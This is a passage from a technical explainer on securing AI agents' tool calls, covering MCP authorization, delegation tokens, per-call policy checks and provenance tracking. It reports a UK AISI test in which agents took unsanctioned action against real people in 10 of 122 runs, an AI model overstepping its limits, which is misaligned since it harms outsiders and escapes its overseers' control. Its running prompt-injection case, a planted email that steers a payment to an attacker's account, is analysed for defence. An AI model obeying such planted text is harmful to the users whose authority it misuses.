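The guidance also warns about proxy servers that connect many clients to an outside service under a single client ID. With such a proxy, the client registration attack described earlier can work without Dana's approval. Suppose she once approved the proxy's access to the company's bank, and the bank's login page left a cookie in her browser recording her consent. When she clicks the attacker's link, the login page finds the cookie and skips the consent screen. To prevent this, proxies must ask for the user's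 consent separately for each client and show where they will send the login code.

### How the assistant gets a token for one server

The official rules for obtaining tokens are in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the revision of 28 July 2026. They apply OAuth to remote tool servers. The harness is the client, the payment server accepts tokens, and a separate authorization server logs Dana in and issues them. (One company may run both servers.) If the assistant has never used the payment server before, the process works like this:

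1. The harness sends a call without a token. The payment server refuses it and returns the address of a document that names the authorization server it uses.
2. The harness fetches that document, then the authorization server's own description, which lists its login address and the features it supports. The harness records the authorization server's identifier, called the issuer.
3. The harness identifies itself with a client ID. This can be a web address where the authorization server finds a description of the assistant, including the return addresses it may use.
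4. The harness opens the login page in Dana's browser. Its request lists the permissions it wants, names the payment server as the place where it will use the token, and includes a hash of a newly generated secret.
5. Dana logs in and approves the request. The authorization server sends her browser back to the harness with a one-time code and, if it supports this, its issuer identifier.
6. The harness checks the identifier against the one it recorded. It then exchanges the code for a token and reveals the secret, which shows that it made the original request.
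7. The harness sends the token with every call. The payment server checks each time that the token is valid and that the token's audience, the intended recipient, is this server.

Another OAuth standard, RFC 8707, defines how to name the server a token is intended for. If the exchange-rate server passes its token to the payment server, the payment server rejects it because the token names a different audience. This works only if the authorization server supports RFC 8707, and not all do. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires the harness to name the server even when the authorization server lacks that support, and requires tool servers to reject any token they cannot confirm was meant for them.

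The issuer check protects a harness that uses several authorization servers. An attacker who controls one of them could try to trick the harness into sending him a code issued by an honest one. The protection is incomplete because authorization servers "should" include their identifier but don't have to. If a server neither includes its identifier nor advertises that it will, the harness proceeds without the check.

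If the payment server needs to contact a bank to carry out the transfer, it must obtain a separate token from the bank's authorization server. It must not forward the token it received from the harness.

The process starts with addresses supplied by a server the harness may have no reason to trust. A malicious tool server can return the address of a machine inside the company's network, and the harness might send a request to it. Some cloud systems provide credentials at such addresses. The Model Context Protocol advises developers to block private addresses and check redirects.

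The web address used as a client ID is also weaker evidence than the workload certificates described earlier. Dissanayaka (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* that it identifies a client without authenticating a particular running agent. If the client runs on a user's own computer, another program there may be able to claim the same ID.

### Old rules, new rules and an optional system

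Much of this predates the July revision. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) for June, that month's revision separated tool servers from authorization servers and made clients name the server for which they want a token. The June text already included the audience check and the ban on passthrough. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) for November lists the addition of web addresses as client IDs, and its *Key Changes* (2026) lists what changed in July.

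| Rule | What it helps to prevent | In the specification by |
|---|---|---|
| The harness finds the authorization server through the tool server's metadata | Logging in at the wrong server | June 2025 |
| The harness names the intended server, and that server checks the audience | Use of a token at another service | June 2025 |
| A tool server must not forward the client's token | Relaying of stolen tokens and misleading logs | June 2025 |
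| A web address can serve as the client ID | Separate registration with every authorization server | November 2025 |
| The harness checks the issuer whenever the response includes it | Sending a code to the wrong authorization server | July 2026 |
| The harness must not reuse its client credentials with another authorization server | Confusion between authorization servers | July 2026 |

The July revision also deprecated automatic client registration, which caused flaws in almost all the servers that Zhou and colleagues tested in depth. Authorization servers may keep it for older software, so attacks that depend on it will remain possible for some time. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, observes that none of the July changes is fundamentally new, since OAuth systems have dealt with the same problems for years. Companies that already run such systems can therefore adapt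 software and procedures they know.

But authorization is still optional in the July 2026 version of MCP, as it was in the June 2025 version. A tool server can ignore all these rules and still conform to MCP, so a company that wants them followed has to check each server itself. Local servers that use standard input and output should not follow these rules and should instead get their credentials from the machine they run on.

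### What Dana's token could contain

MCP leaves the details of the authorization server to whoever runs it, including most of what a token contains. A well-designed token for Dana's payments could look like this once decoded (the names and addresses are fictitious).

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.payments.example",
  "sub": "dana@company.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://company.example/finance/accounts-assistant"
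  },
  "aud": "https://mcp.payments.example",
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "supplier_payment",
      "actions": ["send_payment"],
      "max_amount_eur": "10000.00"
    }
  ],
  "iat": 1794819600,
  "exp": 1794820200
}
```

The authorization server, named in `iss`, signs the token, so the assistant cannot raise its own limit. Dana is the subject (`sub`), the assistant is the actor (`act`), and the payment server is the audience (`aud`). The token permits supplier payments of up to €10,000 each. The last two lines give the issue and expiry times in seconds. They are 600 apart, so the token lasts ten minutes. It is still a bearer token unless another field ties it to a private key.

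The `act` field comes from RFC 8693, which defines token exchange. The harness sends the authorization server a token that represents Dana, a credential that represents the assistant, and the name of the service it needs to call. If the server allows the assistant to act for Dana, it returns a new token that names both of them. The standard also permits impersonation, in which the new token names only Dana.

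The `authorization_details` field comes from RFC 9396, *Rich Authorization Requests* (2023). OAuth permissions are usually short labels called scopes, such as `payments:send`, which have no field for an amount or a recipient. RFC 9396 lets a client request permissions in a structured form that can include both. Each service defines the types it accepts, so the payment provider would have to define `supplier_payment` and write the code that enforces `max_amount_eur`, or its server will accept a payment of any size.

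The standards listed as the basis for MCP's authorization rules include neither RFC 8693 nor RFC 9396. An MCP server can use them, but a harness from another developer may be unable to request such a token. The tianpan.co blog post *OAuth in MCP* (May 2026) points to an open request for explicit token exchange in MCP and claims that companies are improvising this part of their systems.

Scopes work in ordinary MCP, and a harness can start with few of them. If Dana's assistant later tries to cancel a payment and its token doesn't allow this, the server refuses the call and names the missing scope. The harness can then ask Dana to approve a token that includes it. This keeps the assistant from holding permissions it may never need, but planted text can also trigger a new consent request, which Dana might approve because it appears in the middle of her own task.

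### From agent to sub-agent to tool

Suppose the accounts assistant checks invoices but hands each payment to a separate payment agent. Authority passes from Dana to the assistant, then to the payment agent, which calls `send_payment`.

The easiest method is for the assistant to give the payment agent its own token, but this has the same drawbacks as sharing Dana's password. With token exchange, the assistant instead obtains a token meant for the payment agent. The payment agent presents that token along with its own credential and receives a new one for the payment server. The relevant part of the new token looks like this:

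```json
{
  "sub": "dana@company.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://company.example/finance/payment-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://company.example/finance/accounts-assistant"
    }
  }
}
```

The outer actor is the agent making the call, and the inner actor is the agent that passed it the work. A longer chain would have more layers.

Permissions should shrink at each step, so that the payment agent gets only what it needs for one payment.

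| Party | What it may do | Highest payment | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Pay invoices and add suppliers | €50,000 | While she has this job |
| Accounts assistant | Pay supplier invoices | €10,000 | Ten minutes |
| Payment agent | Pay invoice 4417 | €8,200 | Two minutes |

Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, express this rule as an intersection. If *C*<sub>1</sub> is the set of operations that the first party grants to the second, *C*<sub>2</sub> the set granted at the next step, and so on, then the last agent's authority *D* must satisfy

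D ⊆ C<sub>1</sub> ∩ C<sub>2</sub> ∩ … ∩ C<sub>k</sub>

An operation is allowed only if every grant along the path includes it. The assistant can't let the payment agent add suppliers, because Dana never gave the assistant that right. RFC 8693 doesn't guarantee this, because it leaves the decision to the authorization server, which could issue a token with broader permissions if its policy were badly written.

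The record of who was responsible can lose information at several points along the chain. If the authorization server issues tokens that name only Dana, neither agent appears in the provider's log. If the payment server contacts the bank with its own credential, it complies with the ban on passthrough, but the bank may learn nothing about Dana or her agents. Even a complete list of actors doesn't include what the assistant told the payment agent, since that instruction is usually sent as ordinary text. If a payment went to the wrong account, the provider's log could not show whether the assistant passed on the wrong number or the payment agent introduced it.

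Transaction tokens, a design from the IETF's OAuth working group, address part of this problem within a single organization. When the payment provider receives the call, its first service exchanges the access token for a short-lived signed token with a unique transaction number, Dana's identity and the payment details. Every later service in the provider's system receives the same token and can compare its task with those details. If a compromised service tries to change the amount or the account, the next one can detect the mismatch. Investigators can also use the transaction number to match entries in different logs.

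Services are supposed to pass a transaction token along, unlike an MCP access token, because its audience is the provider's whole internal system. It isn't meant for use outside that system, so it isn't sent with the payment from Dana's company to the provider or from the provider to the bank. Like TLS, it also preserves the account number it is given, even if that number is wrong.

### Proposals for delegation between agents

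*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system of three tokens that extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard for logging in. One token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third, the delegation token, links the two and states what the agent may do. The paper also discusses how to turn a user's instructions into formal access rules that people can inspect. It argues for adopting the design but doesn't test a working system.

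In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) built and tested part of what agents from different organizations would need. Each organization runs a certificate authority for its own agents and exchanges public keys with its partners. Software outside the model checks the caller's identity and certificate, compares the agent's setup with an approved version, and applies fixed rules to each tool call.

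Nguyen and Husain tested the checks in a simulated group of eight organizations resembling universities, with agents for tasks such as admissions and financial aid. They ran 14 types of attack on five models, with five wordings and three repetitions each, but skipped some combinations whose results they could work out from the design. A panel of language models judged whether each attack had failed. The share of attacks stopped rose from 43% without the checks to 84% with all of them, and from 40% to 80% for the 11 types tested at every stage. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often as before.

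In one attack that tested delegation, an agent in one organization told an agent in another to mark a student as graduated and save the change. A fixed rule that let outside requests read records but never change them raised the share of these attacks stopped from 16% to 71%. Nguyen and Husain explain that the rule applies only when the agent calls the expected function for writing to the database.

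The prompt injection results are closer to Dana's problem. The system stopped 51% of these attacks without the identity checks and 52% with them, because none of the checks addresses instructions hidden in data. Of the five models tested, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, some resisted far better than others. All five are much weaker than the best models of 2026, so both figures would probably be higher today, though because of better models and not the identity checks.

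The simulation also left out the hardest parts of delegation. All eight organizations ran in a single process, where one monitor could trace every call to its origin. Nguyen and Husain therefore didn't build delegation tokens, which they consider necessary only when the services are separate. Their signed log records which agent requested an action and which model carried it out, but not who delegated to whom. They released a separate software package that uses the IETF's draft formats for workload tokens, but the test results come from the simulation.

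Agent-ZTA deals with another weakness of tokens, which is that circumstances can change after one has been issued. Suppose the company discovers that someone has taken control of the accounts assistant a minute after the assistant passed invoice 4417 to the payment agent. The payment agent's token is still valid. RFC 8693 tells the payment server to base its decision on Dana and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. Khan and Syed would have the decision take account of the assistant's condition as well. They define what an agent may do at time *t* as

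E(t) = D ∩ C(t) ∩ K(t)

where *D* is the authority it received, *C*(*t*) is what the company currently allows for this branch of the work, and *K*(*t*) is what its policy allows given the condition of the agents involved. *E* can shrink or recover, but it can never exceed *D*.

A problem with one agent can affect agents both above and below it in the chain of delegation. If the payment agent reads something malicious, the system can restrict the assistant's part of the same task without stopping the assistant's other work. It can also put the affected branch into a "jail" mode, in which the agents might read diagnostic information but not make payments. If the system lacks required information about an agent's condition, it refuses the call. This is safer, but a faulty monitor could stop legitimate payments.

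Khan and Syed proved that the rules have certain properties under stated assumptions and worked through examples by hand, but they built no software and took no measurements. They acknowledge that an existing policy engine could apply similar rules if it received the same information. The design also depends on another system to detect problems with an agent. In Dana's case, nobody has recognized the planted email as malicious, so every agent's condition is still "normal" and Agent-ZTA gives no reason to refuse the payment.

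### What a valid token leaves open

The fraudulent call satisfies every field of Dana's token. The assistant is acting for her, the payment server is the intended audience, the token permits supplier payments, €8,200 is below the limit, and the ten minutes haven't passed.

The company could close part of this gap with a more specific token. RFC 9396 includes an example of a payment request that states the amount and the recipient's account. If Dana approved a token for account 20443321, the server could refuse to pay any other account. As with a signed payment, this works only if the account number in the request is right, so ordinary software should copy it from the approved invoice list. Relying on Dana to catch a wrong number when she gives consent is less safe, because someone with 40 invoices to pay is unlikely to check every account number carefully.

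Consent can also become outdated. Suppose Dana approves the payments at nine o'clock and learns five minutes later that Northfield delivered the wrong paper. Her token still permits the payment. Some authorization servers also issue refresh tokens, which let the harness obtain new access tokens without asking her again. Long tasks need this, but the assistant may still be acting on Dana's original consent hours later. Dissanayaka notes that an agent may act hundreds of calls after the user's approval, in ways the user never expected.

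She describes the limit of OAuth this way: "It does not tell you the agent should have wanted it." The token records that Dana let the assistant pay suppliers, but not whether this payment serves her request.

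## Why identity is not permission, and how each call can be checked

When the accounts assistant sends €8,200 to account 20449078, its certificate and Dana's token still pass every check. The assistant is now a hijacked authorized agent, meaning that its credentials are valid but planted text is directing how it uses them.

Stronger authentication doesn't help against this version of the confused deputy. Revoking the token would lock out a thief who held a copy, but here it only interrupts Dana's work, and the assistant may read the same email again once it has a new token.

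An agent can also exceed its authority without any injection. In a July 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs. However, Out-Law reports that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some of the models' safeguards.

The payment needs a check of the action itself, by software that planted text cannot persuade.

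### A decision on every call

Zero-trust designs divide this check between two components. The policy enforcement point sits between the agent and the tool and holds each call until it receives a decision. The policy decision point makes that decision by applying written rules to the caller, the user, the action, the resource and the context. For Dana's payment, the caller is the accounts assistant, the user is Dana, the action is `send_payment`, the resource is invoice 4417, and the context includes the amount and destination account.

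Both components are ordinary software that never reads the email. The account number in the call may still come from the email, so the rules must compare that number with a separate record.

The rules list what the assistant may do, and the enforcement point blocks everything else by default. A list of forbidden accounts would be much weaker, because the outsider can open a new account that isn't on it. The enforcement point should also block the call if the decision point is offline or the invoice record is missing.

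The agent must not be able to bypass the enforcement point. A check inside the harness is easy to add, but an agent that can run commands on the same machine might contact the payment server directly. The credential proxy described earlier is a better place for the check because only the proxy holds the payment token, so a call that bypasses it fails. The payment provider can also enforce limits, but it doesn't have the company's list of approved invoices.

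### A policy for the payment tool

The rules for `send_payment` can be short. This example uses the style of Cedar, a policy language developed at Amazon:

```cedar
permit (
  principal == Agent::"accounts-assistant",
  action == Action::"send_payment",
  resource in InvoiceList::"approved"
)
when {
  context.user in Team::"accounts-payable" &&
  resource.status == "unpaid" &&
  context.amount_cents == resource.amount_cents &&
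  context.account == resource.supplier_account
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"send_payment",
  resource
)
when { context.amount_cents > 1000000 };
```

The `permit` rule lets the accounts assistant pay an approved, unpaid invoice for a member of Dana's team, provided the amount and account match the invoice record. The `forbid` rule blocks any payment above €10,000. Cedar denies a request that no `permit` rule matches, and a matching `forbid` rule overrides every `permit`.

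When a call arrives, the proxy takes these steps:

1. It checks the assistant's certificate and reads Dana's name from the signed token.
2. It takes the invoice number from the call and fetches that invoice's record from the company's own system.
3. It sends the decision point the record, the user, and the amount and account from the call.
4. If the decision is to permit the call, it adds the payment token and forwards the call. Otherwise it returns an error to the harness.

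| Condition | Honest call | Planted call |
|---|---|---|
| The caller is the accounts assistant | Yes | Yes |
| The user is in accounts payable | Yes | Yes |
| Invoice 4417 is approved and unpaid | Yes | Yes |
| The amount matches the record | Yes, €8,200 | Yes, €8,200 |
| The account matches the record | Yes, 20443321 | No, the call has 20449078 |
| Decision | Permit | Deny |

After the denial, the model reads the error and can retry with the account on file or tell Dana about the mismatch. If it follows the email's instructions and tries again, the call will be denied again.

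The proxy has to fetch the invoice record itself. If it accepted the caller's description of the invoice, the assistant could supply the outsider's account for both sides of the comparison. Liu introduced a similar mistake into a runtime by letting the caller's description of a resource override the software's own lookup, and an unauthorized read succeeded. The proxy must also mark the invoice as in progress before it forwards the call, or two simultaneous calls could both find it unpaid.

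### Rules for tasks that nobody planned

A person can write the payment rules in an afternoon because the tool has few legitimate uses, but many agents have much broader jobs. If a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice, nobody knows which tools the agent will need until it has read the email. Critics of written policies point out that no administrator can anticipate every such request.

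In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a policy for each task and ordinary software enforces it. The policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid calls to a named tool. A rule can compare an argument with a fixed value, test whether it is in a list, or match it against a text pattern. The software checks `forbid` rules before `allow` rules and blocks any call that matches neither. A rule can also specify whether, after a block, the agent stops, the user decides, or the model receives an explanation and continues.

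In the to-do list example, the first policy allows only a search for Alice's email. The tasks on the list are to summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that name. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the software blocks the call, and the agent still posts the summary.

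If a model writes the rules, planted text might mislead that model too. To reduce this risk, Progent has the model write the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before it sees any outside text. After each tool call, the model decides, without seeing the result, whether the policy might need an update. It reads the result and drafts a new policy only if the answer is yes.

A solver, a program that settles logical questions by proof, then compares the draft with the current policy. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only when

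A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The draft may remove permissions, but if it would allow any new call, it needs approval from a person or a fixed setting. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement.

They tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer:

| Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defense | 39.9% |
| The model writes one policy from the user's request and never updates it | 2.5% |
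| The model also updates the policy, and the system accepts every added permission | 1.0% |
| A careful person reviews the first policy and every added permission | 0% |

On another benchmark, ASB, which has ten kinds of agent, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools with names and descriptions closely resembling those of legitimate tools, and hand-written rules stopped them all. Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many user tasks as before on both benchmarks.

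The 1.0% result is little evidence about the solver, because in that setting the system accepted every added permission and the solver never stopped one. The low rate shows that the model usually wrote sensible policies even after reading planted text. Three attacks aimed at the policy writer raised the success rate only slightly. But two of them used fixed phrases and the third used an existing automated tool, so they were weaker tests than the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues.

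*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that text planted in tool results may lead Progent's update mechanism to relax its restrictions. The solver addresses this risk for added permissions, as long as someone reviews those additions or the system refuses them all.

The solver's check doesn't help if the first policy is too broad. Dana's request names no account, so that policy might let the assistant pay any account. If the assistant then reads the planted email, the email could mislead the model into narrowing the rule to account 20449078, and the solver would accept the change because the new policy allows fewer calls. A fixed, hand-written rule that limits payments to known suppliers' accounts would prevent this, and Progent lets such rules override anything the model writes.

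So people don't need to write rules for everything an agent might do. They can write fixed rules for the few tools that move money, delete records or send data out, and a model can restrict the other tools for each task. This approach works least well when the user lets an outside document decide everything the agent should do. If Dana asked the assistant to do whatever Northfield's email said, the email would define the task, and a policy based on her request could hardly limit what the assistant did.

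### Testing the checks themselves

Policies also depend on the software that enforces them. Liu's benchmark for such software, published in June 2026 and revised in November, sets eight requirements for runtimes that handle MCP-style tool calls. Besides the matching grant described earlier, these include rejecting expired or revoked grants, accepting each approval only once, and recording the reason for each refusal.

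Liu built two systems that meet these requirements. One, HCP, keeps a central record of tasks, permissions and stored data. The other is a gateway that checks calls as they pass through it. Liu tested both systems and three weaker configurations on 18 scripted attacks and 25 legitimate jobs. The weaker configurations that had connection checks inspected details such as tool descriptions, message headers and resource ownership, and asked an operator to confirm risky actions. A script played the operator and always gave the same answer.

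| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded, of 18 | Legitimate jobs completed, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| No checks on execution | 18 | 25 |
| Connection checks, operator always approves | 11 | 24 |
| Connection checks, operator always declines | 3, with 1 inconclusive | 14 |
| HCP | 0 | 25 |
| Gateway | 0 | 25 |

Liu designed the attacks around the same eight requirements that the two systems enforce, which makes the perfect scores weaker evidence of security. Still, the fact that both systems got the same results suggests that a company can put these checks in an existing gateway without adopting a new central runtime. To find out which checks mattered, Liu removed them one at a time from copies of HCP. Six more attacks succeeded without the check for a matching grant, while removing any other check let through at most two.

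Both systems rely on the connector to report accurately which resource a tool will access. A malicious connector running inside the same program could bypass them.

Liu also ran the systems with live models and real MCP servers, and these tests exposed three boundaries.

The evidence that the checks stop a live hijacked model rests on ten calls by one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, because no other model was seen attempting an attack. In 24 AgentDojo tasks, planted text reached GPT-6.1 Sol in 141 of 144 sessions, but the model never tried to carry out the attacker's goal. DeepSeek V4 Pro tried to in some sessions. Four attacks succeeded when it ran without checks, while the two systems blocked all ten calls it aimed at an attacker's goal. In a follow-up with three other models and an attacker that revised its text after a failure, no model attempted the attack in any of the 209 conclusive tests.

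Strict grants can also block legitimate calls whose arguments differ from the permitted ones. Liu derived the permitted arguments from AgentDojo's reference answers, so a call could be blocked because the agent chose another title for a calendar entry. In the 24-task study, the systems denied 40 calls unrelated to an attack. The differences from the permitted arguments were mostly in dates or times, channel names, titles and cities.

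The last limit is that permission for a single call does not prevent sensitive content from being sent as an ordinary argument to an approved destination. Liu demonstrated this with real MCP servers. An agent allowed to read a secret note and write to a certain file could copy the secret into that file, because each call was permitted. In Dana's company, a rule might let the assistant email Northfield about its invoices. The rule would check the recipient's address, but the message could contain another supplier's prices.

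A session-wide limit stopped Liu's agent from copying the secret by blocking such writes after the agent had read the note. But the limit also blocked an unrelated note, because it applied regardless of what the agent was sending. Telling the two cases apart requires labels on the arguments that show where their data came from.

### Calls that are harmful in combination

Two permitted calls can do damage together even if neither carries a secret. Suppose the company also let the assistant update suppliers' bank details. The planted email could lead it to change Northfield's account to 20449078 and then pay the invoice. The payment would match the record, so the policy above would permit it.

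An administrator who foresees this can deny the assistant access to supplier records, or block payments to any account that changed in the past few days. Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, try to find such combinations without anyone having to foresee them. They argue that most agents have a limited job, so their normal runs resemble one another. For example, an email agent could forward a message and then delete it, but it rarely has a reason to unless an attacker is using it and wants to remove the traces.

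Agent-Sentry records the order of tool calls in past runs and the source of each argument. It then examines each new action in up to three stages:

1. A classifier compares the action's place in the sequence and the sources of its arguments with past runs. It allows the action, blocks it or marks it as unclear.
2. For unclear actions, the software checks whether sensitive values such as recipients and account numbers are on a list from earlier legitimate runs or come from a source it can verify.
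3. If the action is still unclear, a language model compares it with the user's request and a short extract from the outside text.

Sequeira and colleagues report in their summary that the system blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs, but they fitted and tested the rules on the same runs. On runs held back from the fitting, the rules blocked 93.2% of attacks and allowed 87.1% of legitimate runs. These figures are a better guide to how the system would perform on new work.

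The classifier also has trouble with agents whose work looks different from the training examples. When the researchers trained it on their own larger collection of runs and tested it on the original benchmark tasks, it allowed only 64.4% of legitimate runs. Many of those tasks leave important details, such as the account to pay, to a file the agent reads, which resembled an injection.

Agent-Sentry relies on the model that drives the agent to identify where each argument came from, and planted text could influence the result. Agent-Sentry checks some of these attributions, for example by searching the named source for the value, but Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't remove the dependence on the model. They also say that the language model in the last stage won't reliably catch a fake invoice that looks real but has the attacker's account number. The payment policy would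 catch it because the number doesn't match the company's record.

### Calls that change meaning before they run

A call can also pass every check but have a different effect because the tool has changed. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found an example in GitHub's official MCP server. A request to create a project without specifying its visibility creates a public project in version 1.3.0 and a private one in version 1.4.0.

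Suppose a model sees the newer tool description and correctly omits the privacy setting. While the call waits for approval, an administrator rolls the server back to the older version. The approved call then runs unchanged and exposes the project. Checking the arguments would not catch this, since they are still valid.

A tool's description doesn't always reveal a change in what the tool does. Kim and Kang found two releases of a database tool with the same relevant description. In a supposedly read-only mode, one release changed data and the other refused the call. They also tested a hosted model with an artificial tool whose default changed while calls were held for permission. All 12 calls held through the change had the new, unauthorized effect.

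Their remedy, formation-consistent dispatch, works like this:

1. When the model writes a call, the trusted software around it records the exact tool version whose description the model saw.
2. It may also record one replacement version, if an analysis of that version's source code shows that this particular call would stay within its approved effects.
3. The gateway sends the call to the original version for as long as that version is available.
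4. After the original has fully retired, the gateway may use the recorded replacement. If there isn't one, the call fails, and the model has to write a new call.
5. Just before the action takes effect, a final check confirms that the right version is running.

Kim and Kang compared this with simpler rules after retiring version 1.4.0 of the GitHub server and leaving 1.3.0 as the replacement. Three pending calls asked for a private project, and three omitted the setting.

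| Rule after the original version retires | Explicitly private calls completed | Calls that created a public project |
|---|---|---|
| Run only on the original version | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Allow every call on the replacement | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The check added well under a millisecond on one machine. With several gateways sharing a registry, it added about 10 milliseconds to a typical call when calls ran one at a time. The analysis is a bigger burden than this delay, because an expert has to write and review a profile for each supported tool function. The guarantee holds only if that profile covers all the relevant effects. Four such profiles handled 29 of 32 releases without changes, and the other three releases needed manual review.

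Many companies could get part of the benefit more cheaply by requiring callers to state every setting that affects security. In these tests, a call that explicitly asked for a private project meant the same thing in both versions.

### What strict rules cost

A company could block every attack by blocking every call, so the loss of legitimate work matters as much as the attack rate. Sequeira and colleagues tested Progent and their own system on two similar benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, and on their own collection of 5,380 runs. Their figures can be compared with those in Liu's follow-up study, although the tests and measures differ.

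| System | Test | Legitimate work that succeeded | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu's gateway | 24 AgentDojo tasks, three models | 88%, compared with 99% without checks | No model attempted one |
| Progent | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 93.7% | 88.4% |
| Progent | Collection by Sequeira and colleagues | 69.2% | 97.7% |
| Agent-Sentry, fitted rules | AgentDojo and AgentDyn, held-back runs | 87.1% | 93.2% |
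| Agent-Sentry, trained classifier | Collection by Sequeira and colleagues, held-back runs | 96.4% | 96.8% |

Sequeira and colleagues' 69.2% result for Progent conflicts with the small losses reported by its developers, Shi and colleagues. Sequeira and colleagues have a competing system, and they gave Progent one policy for each agent instead of a new policy for each task. Their result is therefore a reason for caution about fixed lists, but it is a poor test of Progent as it was designed.

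In one of their cases, an office agent has good reason to email a colleague named Lily in some tasks. In another task, the user asks only to delete a calendar event, but planted text tells the agent to email Lily. A fixed list of allowed recipients either includes her address and lets the attack succeed, or omits it and blocks the legitimate emails. A policy for the current task can allow the email only when the user has asked for one.

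Relaxing the rules indiscriminately is risky too. Liu reexamined 241 calls that the two systems had denied during the AgentDojo studies. Only one was equivalent to a permitted call, and more tolerance for date formats, city names or capital letters would not have changed any decision. When Liu replayed the sessions and approved the first denied call in each, four attacks succeeded. But a call that differs from the reference answer isn't necessarily wrong, since a user may not care what title an agent gives a meeting.

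Companies can reduce these losses by being strict only about the arguments that carry risk. The payment policy fixes the amount and account but doesn't restrict the message on Northfield's bank statement, so the assistant can choose the wording. A denial also doesn't have to end the task, because the agent can correct the call or ask for help.

Delay is a minor problem by comparison. Liu's gateway added at most a tenth of a millisecond to a file copy that took 2.3 milliseconds, while GPT-6.1 Sol typically took 4.6 seconds for each response. Agent-Sentry's language model takes 1.2 seconds for each decision, but the version with a trained classifier used it for only 3.1% of actions. For Dana's company, the main expenses would be writing the rules, keeping supplier records accurate and dealing with wrongly blocked payments.

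### When a person should approve

Some decisions depend on facts that no rule can check, such as whether Northfield has really changed banks. The policy can then send the call to a person, who is still making an authorization decision and needs the relevant facts as much as the policy engine does.

A request that says "Allow the assistant to pay Northfield?" would not help Dana, because she does want to pay Northfield. If her company wanted her to look at mismatched payments, she would need something more like this:

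```text
PAYMENT BLOCKED: account does not match supplier record

Invoice:          4417, Northfield Paper
Amount:           EUR 8,200.00
Account on file:  20443321
Account in call:  20449078
Requested by:     accounts-assistant, for Dana
```

Ordinary software should fill in these lines from the call and the company's records, because a summary by the model could repeat the email's claim that this is a routine change of bank. The window must also show everything the call will send. In the WhatsApp attack, the stolen messages were out of view.

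Dana's answer should apply only to this call. In HCP, an approval is tied to one caller and one exact request, expires after a set time and works only once. The software also checks permissions again after the answer arrives, so the call fails if the company withdrew the assistant's access while she was deciding. Kim and Kang's results suggest recording the tool's version too, since the tool could change during a long wait for approval.

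Approval fatigue is the tendency to accept requests without reading them after seeing many harmless ones. Suppose Dana has to confirm 40 payments a week, or about 2,000 a year, and one of them is fraudulent. She will probably stop comparing account numbers long before it arrives. If the policy handles every payment that matches the records, she sees only the exceptions and has a reason to look at each.

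Neither of Liu's scripted operators did as well as rules that distinguished between the calls. The one that always approved let 11 of 18 attacks succeed, while the one that always declined prevented most attacks but also stopped 11 of 25 legitimate jobs.

Progent needs less user input because its solver automatically accepts policy updates that reduce permissions. Only 6% of updates in the AgentDojo tests needed approval. But the 0% attack rate with human review assumes a reviewer who understands security, never allows unrestricted money transfers and rejects every malicious address. Real reviewers get tired and make mistakes, so 0% is a best case.

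Approval is most useful for actions that are rare, hard to reverse and dependent on something a person can find out. For the accounts assistant, the company might divide the decisions this way:

| Action | Decision |
|---|---|
| Read the approved invoice list | The policy allows it |
| Pay an approved invoice to the account on file | The policy allows it |
| Make the first payment to a new supplier | A person approves it |
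| Change a supplier's account | A person approves it after calling the supplier on a number already on file |
| Pay an account that is not on file | The policy denies it, even if Dana approves |

The last row stops Dana from overriding the policy in a hurry. If Northfield really has changed banks, a colleague can call the supplier, update the record and let the assistant try again. An attacker's next target is therefore the supplier record. If the colleague trusts the email and skips the call, the record will contain account 20449078, the policy will permit the payment, and the company will have to rely on monitoring to detect the fraud afterwards.

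## How designs track where data came from

The payment policy can check the account in a call against the company's own record, but many arguments, such as the text of an email to a supplier, have no record to check against. To keep another supplier's prices out of an email to Northfield, the software has to know where its text came from.

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and what other data went into it. Information-flow control uses that record to restrict how the data can be used. Software labels each value by its source, keeps the label when a program copies or combines the value, and checks the label before a tool call. Dorothy Denning published a theory of this for ordinary programs in 1976. The 2026 survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* explains why the idea suits agents: "unsafe behavior can arise from influence, not content alone". For example, the sentence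 about Northfield's new bank is harmless unless it influences a payment.

### The basic rule

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out the rule for agents. Two labels are enough for Dana's payment, T for trusted and U for untrusted. A computed value carries the labels of all its inputs:

label(result) = label(x<sub>1</sub>) ⊔ label(x<sub>2</sub>) ⊔ … ⊔ label(x<sub>n</sub>)

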